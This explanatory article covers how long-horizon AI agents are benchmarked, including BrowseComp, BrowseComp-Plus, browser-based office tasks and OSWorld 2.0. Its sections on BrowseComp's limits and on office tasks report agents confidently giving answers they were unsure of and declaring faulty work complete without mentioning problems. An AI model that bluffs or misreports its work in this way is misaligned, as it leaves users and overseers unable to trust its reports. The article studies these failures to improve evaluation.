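# Testing AI agents on long browsing and tool-use tasks, and why single-turn benchmarks overstate readiness

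## What is a long-horizon tool-use task?

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with access to outside functions, such as a web search, a spreadsheet reader or a booking system. The model requests a function, which is known as a tool call, then reads the result and chooses its next step. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. A long-horizon task needs many tool calls, and the later ones depend on what the earlier ones found or changed, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Examples include finding an obscure fact across dozens of web pages, repairing a fault in a large program, and rebooking a passenger whose flight was cancelled.

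Many of the scores that people use to compare models come from much smaller tasks, in which the model answers a question in one reply. These scores are easy to produce and compare, but it is much less clear what we can learn from them about an agent two hundred tool calls into a job.

### The agent loop

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces its benchmark of tool-using agents with an everyday example, auditing an expense claim. The amount claimed is in a spreadsheet, the amount paid is in a photograph of a receipt, and the rule on what the company reimburses is in a policy document. Suppose the agent has to approve, reduce or reject an $86 claim for a client dinner.

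The agent opens the spreadsheet and finds the row, which gives the receipt's file name. It runs text recognition on the photograph, but the print is smudged and the total could be $66 or $86. So the agent changes its plan, enlarges the bottom half of the picture and runs the recognition again. The total is $86, including $18 for wine. The agent searches the policy for "alcohol" and finds a rule against reimbursing it. It enters $68 in the column for approved amounts, then reopens the row to check that the entry saved, which is its seventh and last call.

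Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, write the loop down formally. At each step the model has a history of the request and of everything it has seen and done so far. From that history it picks an action, which is either a tool *d* with arguments *u* or a command to finish with a final answer. Running the tool has two results:

(f, s′) ← Exec(d, u; s)

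Here *s* is the state of the environment before the call (the files, records and web pages), *s′* is the state afterwards, and *f* is the feedback returned to the model. The model reads *f* directly but learns about *s′* only through what it looks at next, which is why the agent in the example reopened the row.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools and instructions, stores the history and enforces limits on time or steps. Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. To compare models fairly, Liu and colleagues ran all 27 models in one harness with the same 27 tools.

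### The same work as a single question

A single-turn version of the audit has one prompt and ends after one reply. The model is told that a receipt for $86 includes $18 of wine and that the company does not pay for alcohol, and is asked how much to reimburse. It answers $68, and the grader marks it correct. Function-calling tests often work in much the same way. The model gets the facts and a description of a function that records approved amounts, and the test ends after one call. The grader checks whether the model named the right function and filled in the right values.

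The single-turn version leaves out most of the job. Whoever wrote the question has already found the evidence and worked out that the wine matters, which may be the hardest part of the audit. The model doesn't have to keep track of anything between calls, but in the full version the agent must carry the file name, the doubtful total and the goal through every later call as its history grows. Nothing goes wrong in the single-turn version, so it cannot test whether the model would notice a smudged total or just accept $66 and continue. It also doesn't test whether the model knows when to stop, and a real agent can quit before reading the policy or reread the receipt until its budget runs out.

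Single-turn benchmarks also leave out side effects. A wrong figure in a reply only lowers the score, but one that an agent enters in a ledger stays there and can lead to an incorrect payment. An agent that acts on records can also report something different from what it did. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Many agent tests therefore use a terminal-state check, in which the grader inspects the records or files the agent leaves behind, regardless of what the agent says in its closing message.

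### Steps, turns and trajectories

A step is one tool call and its result. A turn is everything the model outputs before it waits for results, which can include several calls. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every message, call and result in order. Some developers call it a transcript or a trace.

Steps and turns differ more than one might expect. Liu and colleagues gave four models the same audit of 32 receipts, and all four got it right.

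| Model | Tool calls | Turns | How it read the receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 | Combined them into four sheets |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 | 32 text-recognition calls in two turns |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 | Text-recognition calls over four turns |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 | Text-recognition calls over eight turns |

The number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) a task consumes is easier to predict from turns than from tool calls. Liu and colleagues tested both predictors across all 27 models. The median R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, was 0.935 with turns and 0.790 with calls.

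Papers use terms like "step" and "turn" differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Liu and colleagues count tool calls as "Steps" and call turns "rounds." In tests with a simulated customer, a turn is often one exchange in the conversation, no matter how many tool calls the agent makes in between.

### Three measures of length

A task's length can be measured by **the fewest actions a perfect agent would need**, which *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls the intrinsic horizon. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions: search, filter by price, sort by rating and so on up to checkout. The dinner claim takes about four, one each for the row, the receipt, the rule and the entry. This measure is attractive because it describes the task rather than the agent. But calculating it requires knowing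 the best route, and the result depends on the tools. An agent that can write a short script may add up a column in one action, while an agent with only a mouse needs forty.

One way to measure a task's length is to count the tool calls an agent makes. This is easy to do, but the count reflects the agent's inefficiency as well as the task's difficulty. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote out minimal human routes for all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, and compared them with the trajectories of 16 agents. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than the tasks required. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer experience under 30 seconds.

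Those agents date from 2025, and success rates have since risen a great deal, but efficiency has lagged behind. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of tasks in one setup but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person took, even though each agent step could include up to four actions.

An agent that makes 50 calls on an easy task is not doing long-horizon work. Wang and colleagues describe such an agent as failing repeatedly at a short task. If it spends 46 of those calls trying to read one photograph, the task still has only four dependent parts, and better vision or a better image tool would fix the problem. An agent that fails a task with 50 necessary actions may interpret images correctly but lose track of the goal. Wasted calls can still slow an agent down. In the two systems that Abhyankar and colleagues profiled, each new prompt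 included the history of all earlier steps, so prompts got longer and model calls slower as the agent went on.

A task's length can be measured by the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known use of this measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the length. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

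A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. The human times come from people new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and a colleague who knows the code might need far less time.

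The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI system that progresses from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that progresses from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both increases are tenfold.

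Measures of task length can conflict on what makes a task long. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. In some of their test families, Wang and colleagues lengthen a task by joining independent tasks into a single workflow and adding up the actions. Under METR's rule, an audit of 32 receipts is a short task repeated if each receipt stands alone. If the auditor must also catch duplicates or apply a monthly cap, the receipts depend on one another and the audit is one longer task. METR's rule seems better when the concern is that early mistakes will spoil later work, though an agent that handles all thousand problems in one session still has to remember which ones it has finished.

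### From single calls to whole tasks

Early research on tool use mostly concerned whether a model could pick the right function and format the call correctly, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard began with that question. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, then compares the function name, arguments and values with acceptable answers. The method scales to thousands of functions because the grader does not have to run them.

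The leaderboard then moved toward longer tasks, as did the rest of the field. The documentation of its software package, also titled *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists single and parallel calls in version 1, functions from companies and open-source contributors in version 2, multi-turn tasks in version 3, and web search and memory in version 4. In 2025, Patil and colleagues reported that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

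Other groups built whole environments. In AppWorld, the agent works across nine connected applications, and the grader checks changes in their databases. In τ-bench, a second model plays a customer who can add constraints or correct the agent midway. OSWorld provides a real operating system, and BrowseComp has agents search the open web for facts that are hard to find but easy to check. Tasks have also become longer. Xu and colleagues put the average at about 20 rounds of interaction in Tool Decathlon and more than 400 tool calls in UltraHorizon.

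Tests that use live outside services are more realistic, but those services can change or fail between one test and the next, so two agents may not face the same task. StableToolBench addresses this by storing and simulating the services' responses, which makes results repeatable but removes some of the unpredictability that an agent meets at work.

### How models learn to use tools

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This gives it language, code and general knowledge, but Xu and colleagues note that models at this stage often get the format or arguments of a call wrong and plan poorly over many steps. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates recorded tool-use trajectories, most of them synthetic because real logs are private and scarce.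 This teaches it the formats and common sequences but gives it little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Agentic reinforcement learning provides that practice because the model attempts multi-step tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour in rewarded attempts more likely. A single "failed" result after forty calls does not identify the call that caused the failure, so some researchers add rewards for individual turns. Supervised fine-tuning can also be skipped, as in ToRL, a method Xu and colleagues describe that applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model.

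### What readiness means

An agent is ready for a job when it meets a stated success rate and stays within a stated limit on harm in the work it will get. Both figures depend on the job. An agent that drafts expense decisions for an accountant to check might be wrong one time in ten and still save effort. An agent that triggers the payments itself would be a liability at the same error rate, and some of its errors would be worse than others, since paying a stranger does more harm than asking for a second photograph. Anthropic similarly distinguishes tools for which one success in several attempts is enough from customer-facing agents that users expect to work every time.

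The kind of work matters as much as the stakes. Liu and colleagues divide their tasks into 148 routine ones, which follow explicit rules or standard methods, and 43 that require the agent to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar the hours in a spreadsheet are based on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved 138 of the routine tasks. Astra solved 28 of the others and Sol solved 22. Accuracy therefore gives a firm a reason to prefer Astra only if its audits include the harder kind of task, and Astra would still fail about one in three of those.

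METR similarly warns that an eight-hour time horizon on its own measure would not mean that AI can take over jobs with an eight-hour day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge, and results that no program can grade.

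## What does BrowseComp measure, and what does it leave out?

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about obscure facts that an agent has to find on the open web. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published it in April 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have since reported scores on it. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a range of years, so a grader can mark a reply as quickly as in a single-turn benchmark, even though the agent may have made dozens of searches to reach it.

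### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp's question writers started with the answer. *LakeQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions over a very large data collection, describes how each writer picked a known fact, then added constraints to the question until only that fact fitted. The writer then ran up to five simple searches to confirm that the answer did not turn up. If another person could find it within ten minutes, the writer added more constraints.

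The writers also confirmed that existing models failed. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), these were ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for web research. So "hard" means hard for the models of early 2025 and for a person with ten minutes.

BrowseComp's questions cover entertainment, science, history, politics, geography and other topics. In one sample question OpenAI published, the agent must work out that Plastic Man is the fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, got help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s.

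The agent replies with an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence as a percentage. A second model then compares the answer with the reference. According to OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a set of test runs by a company that sells access to many models, "1988 to 1996" matches "1988-96", but a different person or place fails. There is no partial credit, and a refusal scores zero. Testers use the confidence figure to calculate calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The confidence figure does not affect the accuracy score.

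### An invented question, search by search

Suppose a writer finds a page about an old ferry on a harbour museum's website. (The ferry and everything else in this example are made up.) The ferry's first name was *Maud Ellery*, and that will be the answer. The writer collects facts about the ferry until the question looks like this:

> A ferry launched in the 1920s came from a shipyard that closed within ten years. A later owner renamed the ferry after a botanist. It sank at its mooring the same year its last captain published a book of poems. What was its original name?

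An agent might begin by searching for the whole question, which brings up only irrelevant pages about famous shipwrecks. It then searches for the most unusual clue, ferries named after botanists, and finds three: the *Clara Moss*, the *Tobias Wren* and the *Ada Finch*. It runs three more searches to find their launch dates and drops the *Clara Moss*, which was launched in 1951. After two searches on the shipyards, it also rules out the *Tobias Wren*, whose yard stayed open until the 1960s.

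That leaves the *Ada Finch*. A local newspaper reports that it sank at its mooring in 1958. A museum newsletter names the last captain, and a library catalogue lists a book of poems by that captain, also from 1958. All the clues now fit, but the question is about the original name, so the agent searches an old shipping register and finds *Maud Ellery*. The agent needed eleven searches in total, while someone who already had the name could have checked it against the museum's page in a couple of minutes.

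The question combines two structures that *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart of BrowseComp, treats separately. The launch date, the shipyard and the botanist are independent constraints, so the agent can look them up in any order and see which ferry satisfies them all. *K-BrowseComp* calls this parallel branching. The poems require a multi-hop search, in which one finding supplies the next query, because the agent can't look for them until it knows the captain's name. *K-BrowseComp* has 140 parallel questions and 160 multi-hop questions.

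A writer who starts from the answer knows that the *Maud Ellery* fits the clues but hasn't checked every other ferry ever built. An agent that found another ferry matching all the clues would get no credit.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

The earliest scores in the table below come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a listing of results dated November 2025, though some of the systems in it are older. Some later scores come from Steel.dev, a leaderboard with notes on how each developer ran the test, and from R&D World (2026), a magazine that compiled developers' figures. The scores for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. All the scores are for one agent working alone.

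| Reported | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 49.7% | Wizwand |
| November 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | Wizwand |
| November 2025 | GPT-5, high effort | 54.9% | Wizwand |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | Wizwand |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Steel.dev |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | R&D World |
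| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |

Scores rose quickly until early 2026 and have since levelled off near 90%. The last four systems in the table are about one point apart, which is too close to rank them. If we treat the 1,266 questions as a sample of the questions the writers might have produced, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Each developer also used its own harness and token limit. Anthropic, for example, gave Opus 5 web search, page fetching, code execution and up to ten million tokens per question.

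Anthropic also reports a score of 93.6% for Opus 5, achieved by a team of ten copies of the model working together on each question. The team ran on a pre-release configuration and scored 3.1 points above the best single agent on that configuration. It was also 5.9 times faster than a single agent with a ten-million-token budget, but it cost more. Other developers' teams show similar gains. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in parallel scored 92.2%, according to Steel.dev, and R&D World gives 93.3% for a team running Mythos 5. So the 93.6% doesn't show that Opus 5 is better on BrowseComp than GPT-6 Astra, whose 91.5% is a single-agent score.

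High scores no longer require the largest models. In September 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights. That is six points above GPT-5.2 Pro's score from nine months earlier, although Steel.dev notes that AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns per question.

With scores this high, BrowseComp has little room left to separate the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra got roughly 108 questions wrong, and some of those may have faulty reference answers or depend on pages that have since disappeared. Anthropic seems to have switched to other benchmarks already. The agentic search section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers two others and leaves BrowseComp out.

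### BrowseComp-Plus and the effect of the search engine

A BrowseComp score depends on the search engine as well as the model. If one agent uses a better search engine than another, or runs a month later when the web has changed, we can't tell from their scores which model searches better. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so every agent searches the same documents and the tester can swap the search tool while keeping everything else the same.

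BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so to build the collection, the researchers first had to find web pages that supported each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find pages that supported each clue. The model returned no usable evidence for 124 questions, and for another 137, the researchers could not download at least one of the pages it cited. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours in total checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. When the evidence was insufficient, they searched for more for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each.

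The collection also needed documents that looked relevant but weren't, since otherwise almost any search would return evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven smaller queries, ran these through Google, and added the resulting pages.

They then compared search tools, or retrievers. BM25, the older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can find a page about a "vessel" that "went down" when the query is about a ferry that sank. With either one, the agent received the first 512 tokens of the top five documents.

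| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Searches per question, Qwen3 | Calibration error, BM25 | Calibration error, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 | 46.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 9.0 | 29.8% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 | 22.0% | 12.8% |
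| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 9.8 | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6.0 | 51.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 57.4% | 59.8% |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.7 | not measured | not measured |

Every model scored higher with the neural retriever. GPT-5 gained 14 points, and Opus 4 more than doubled its score. Most models also made slightly fewer searches, probably because the early results were more useful. The 14 points GPT-5 gained from the search tool alone are far larger than the gaps between the leading models on the live-web BrowseComp in late 2026.

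The model matters too. Opus 4 with the better retriever still scored well below GPT-5 with the worse one. This may be partly because Opus 4 stopped searching sooner, after about 10 searches per question compared with GPT-5's 22. Chen and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20B, a small open model with adjustable reasoning effort. With the neural retriever, it made about 2 searches per question and scored 13.4% at low effort, and made about 24 and scored 34.6% at high effort. At high effort it therefore made more searches than GPT-5 but had half the accuracy. More searches seem to help a given model, but what a model searches for and how it interprets the results must account for much of the difference between models.

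Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that claimed 90% confidence in every answer and got 35% of them right would have a calibration error of 55 points, which is about what GPT-4.1 had. Opus 4 was almost exactly as accurate as GPT-4.1, but its calibration error was only 12.8 points, so it would have been much more useful to someone deciding which answers to double-check. Better search results don't always improve calibration. With the neural retriever, o3 became more accurate, but its calibration error rose from 12.6 to 16.8 points.

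BrowseComp-Plus also has limits. The models it tested date from 2025. It includes only questions for which o3 and the students could assemble evidence, so it may leave out some of the hardest. The agents in the main comparison could not open a full document, and for 13.5% of questions the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contained it. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

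The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To see whether this mattered, the researchers added millions of web pages, bringing it to about 9.8 million documents. With the neural retriever, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1's from 10.4% to 8.3%. They concluded that a larger collection would not change how the systems compare, but they tested only the two weakest agents in the table, so we don't know how much accuracy GPT-5 would have lost.

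A fixed collection of documents lets anyone repeat the test without paying for live searches. The same idea has since proved useful in training. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues cut the time their agents spent waiting for searches 233-fold by using local documents.

### What a high score supports

A high BrowseComp score is good evidence that an agent can keep searching for one fact until it finds it. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the right pages rather than working out the answer from them. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question at the start, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. Qwen3-32B got 83.3% with the documents supplied, compared with 11.7% at best when it did its own searching, even with a tool for reading whole documents.

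One search rarely finds the evidence documents. When the researchers used the full question as a single query, the top five results included 1.2% of them on average with BM25 and 14.5% with the neural retriever. An agent has to break the question up, as in the ferry example, and use what it learns to write better queries.

OpenRouter measured how much persistence matters by running the same models with different turn limits. Its agents saw only excerpts from the search results. With Perplexity as the search provider, the scores were as follows.

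| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |

Sol leads Opus 5 by more than ten points with one turn but trails it by almost seven with 25. A developer who tested both models on a single turn would have chosen Sol, which looks like the wrong choice for a long search. The comparison calls for some caution because the runs covered different subsets of the questions. The 25-turn scores come from 573 questions for Opus 5 and 632 for Sol. The models also did different amounts of work in one turn, with Sol taking 2.1 minutes on average and Opus 5 taking 48 seconds.

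Sol could answer almost half of the questions in one turn, even though the question writers had checked that simple searches would fail. A turn can include more than one search, and today's models know more and write better queries than those of early 2025. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the score overstates how well they search.

The persistence BrowseComp tests is useful in plenty of real work. A lawyer might need to find a company's former name, and a librarian might need to identify a book from a reader's vague memory of the plot. But BrowseComp's questions are puzzles, and few people give a research agent puzzles. Someone planning a harbour exhibition would more likely ask which ferries used the harbour and what happened to them. That question has many answers, so a grader can't mark it by checking for a single name.

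BrowseComp is also expensive to run in full. OpenRouter's best run cost $0.99 per question, so all 1,266 questions would cost about $1,250, and repeating the test five times would cost over $6,000. To reduce the cost, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses a subset of 120 questions, with 60 for development and 60 for validation. A university lab can afford that, but a score near 50% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the test could show only a large improvement.

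### What BrowseComp leaves out

BrowseComp agents only read web pages and don't edit spreadsheets, send payments or cancel bookings, so a bad step wastes time and tokens but does no lasting damage. An agent that opens forty wrong pages before the right one still gets full marks, so a high score is no evidence that it can be trusted with write access.

BrowseComp also has no policies to follow and no user to deal with. The question contains everything the agent needs to know about the task, and nothing changes while the agent works. In the expense audit, by comparison, the agent had to look up the company's rule on alcohol and apply it. A customer might also leave out an important detail or request something the rules forbid. Tests such as τ-bench and AppWorld cover some of this. BrowseComp's successors mostly don't, because they also test whether an agent can find information.

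BrowseComp's successors add other kinds of research. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions with 383 images, and the agent can crop an image or search the web with it. Identifying a ferry from an old photograph would take those skills, which the original BrowseComp cannot test. *K-BrowseComp* consists of Korean questions that people wrote without help from language models, and it tests whether an agent can search well outside the English-language web. There is also a Chinese version and a medical one, MedBrowseComp.

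DeepSearchQA tests completeness with 900 tasks in 17 fields. Each task requires the agent to compile an exhaustive list, such as every ferry that used a certain harbour, and to decide when the list is finished. The F1 score combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the agent listed, so wrong items and omissions both lower it. These tasks are closer to what a researcher does, but they too are nearly solved. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports scores of 94.2% for Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

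BrowseComp does not test writing either. The agent has to explain its answer, but nobody grades the explanation, so an agent that guesses correctly from half the clues scores as well as one that verifies them all. *BrowseComp-Plus* also records which documents the agents cited. Even GPT-5 with the better retriever cited only 62.3% of the evidence documents on average, so a reader checking its answers would often have had to find some of the evidence again.

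DRACO, a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, tests long reports directly. It has 100 tasks based on real users' requests, and a model grades each report against an expert's list of criteria for accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. These realistic tasks make grading less certain. Anthropic notes that changing the grading model can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems stay in the same order. A DRACO score therefore means little unless we know which model graded the reports. BrowseComp's short answers largely avoid that problem, which helps explain why developers adopted it so widely.

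Every BrowseComp question has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would notice that a question has none. Real questions often rest on a mistake. A client might ask for the date of a court ruling that never happened, and the most useful reply would be that the agent found no sign of it. BrowseComp gives zero for both a blank and a wrong answer, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. The confidence an agent states with its answer helps a little, because a well-calibrated agent would report low confidence in a guess. But a model can search very well and still bluff. In the same document that reports 90.8% for Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

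Questions with no answer are hard to write for the open web, because nobody can search all of it to prove that no answer exists. This is easier with a fixed collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus. A tester could delete the evidence documents for a question and see whether the agent reports that it found nothing or gives an answer anyway.

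## How well do agents do on work that takes people hours?

BrowseComp agents only read pages, but most office work ends with a changed file or a submitted form. In two 2026 tests of such work, the best agents scored 98% on a set of office tasks in December, while the best score on a set of longer computer tasks in June was 20.6%. Newer models account for part of the gap, but the tasks also differ in ways that matter for delegating work to an agent.

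### Office tasks from screenshots

The testing company Artificial Analysis built 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, but they proved too easy for the top models. Its *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gives the results as of 8 December. In each task, the agent gets a short brief and some files in a OneDrive folder. It sees the screen only as an image and acts by clicking, scrolling and typing. It can't read the numbers from the page's code, because Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture.

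In one illustrative task, an agent must enter the June total in a spreadsheet of office supplies. The agent reads 130, 52 and 18 from the screenshot, clicks cell C5, types 200 and calls a tool that ends the task. A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. This terminal-state check gives partial credit for each correct item. The same file always gets the same score because no model is involved in grading.

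The agent has 15 browser tools, a tool for finishing, and a batch tool that runs several browser actions in one call. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 if the agent must deliver a second file, and the time limit is two hours. The strongest models need far less than that. The times below are estimated from how much text each model generates and how fast, so they leave out time spent waiting for pages.

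| Model | All 52 tasks | Without the two line-following tasks | Estimated minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | 1.5 |

Most of the points these models lost were on two tasks that ask the agent to follow a drawn line. Opus 5.5 lost points only on those two, so it must have averaged roughly half marks on them and full marks on the other 50. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and adding more of what agents had struggled with, but none of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. It therefore seems reasonable to call this kind of task solved, at least for the strongest models.

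The remaining errors come mostly from reading. Artificial Analysis audited seven models, and misread values caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Five of the models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. An agent that reads the 52 as 62 would enter a total of 210, and nothing on the screen would look wrong afterwards.

This may be why the agents' own reports were unhelpful. The prompt told each agent to finish once it believed the work was complete. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the agent reporting the work as done without mentioning any limitations, so a manager who read only the closing messages would have missed those faulty files. Running the task again is also a weak remedy, because for the four models that Artificial Analysis checked, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model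 got wrong every time.

### The same files with code tools

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models the same briefs and files but with tools to run code, view an image and finish the task. The top models scored two to three points higher, which makes sense if most of their errors in the browser came from misreading the screen. The cost per attempt also fell, from $0.17 to $0.087 for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus 5.5.

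The saving was larger on longer jobs. Artificial Analysis wrote 25 banking tasks based on a scenario in AA-Briefcase, another of its evaluations. The tasks have a median of 10 source files and allow between 350 and 900 turns. Code tools cut the cost of these tasks by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. A firm that can give an agent direct access to its files has little reason to make it click through a browser. The screenshot result matters most for software that an agent can use only through the screen.

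### OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld, the desktop test described earlier, is also close to solved. Its median task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. That month the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a test with much longer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The workflows involve email, banking, team chat, and specialist software for tasks such as video editing and engineering design.

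In one workflow, a harder version of the expense claim, the agent has to file a reimbursement report in an old web portal, following a PDF guide to the account codes. The receipts are hard to read, and the evidence for the charges is split between an email inbox and a bank account. The agent also needs personal details that appear only in an earlier report. A new email arrives while it is working and changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user before submitting.

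The researchers control all of this by hosting 31 imitation websites themselves. A second model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts. The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which gives a partial score. The main score counts only tasks the agent completes in full. Programs do most of the checking, and model graders contribute 11.5% of the total score. Before release, two people worked through each task, and the researchers looked for loopholes, such as a grader accepting a driving route when the task asked for a walking route.

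The table shows some of the results with a limit of 500 turns. "Batched" means the agent could make several tool calls in one turn.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single calls | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 |
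| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single calls | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | 253 | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6, single calls | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | 179 | $7 |

The often-quoted average of 318 tool calls belongs to one model in one setup, and GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many.

The 20.6% is not directly comparable with the 98% from the office test, because the office score includes partial credit. Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8% is a closer match for the 98%. Under the strict rule, Opus 5.5 would score at least 96% on the office test, since it got full marks on 50 of the 52 tasks. The gap is large with or without partial credit.

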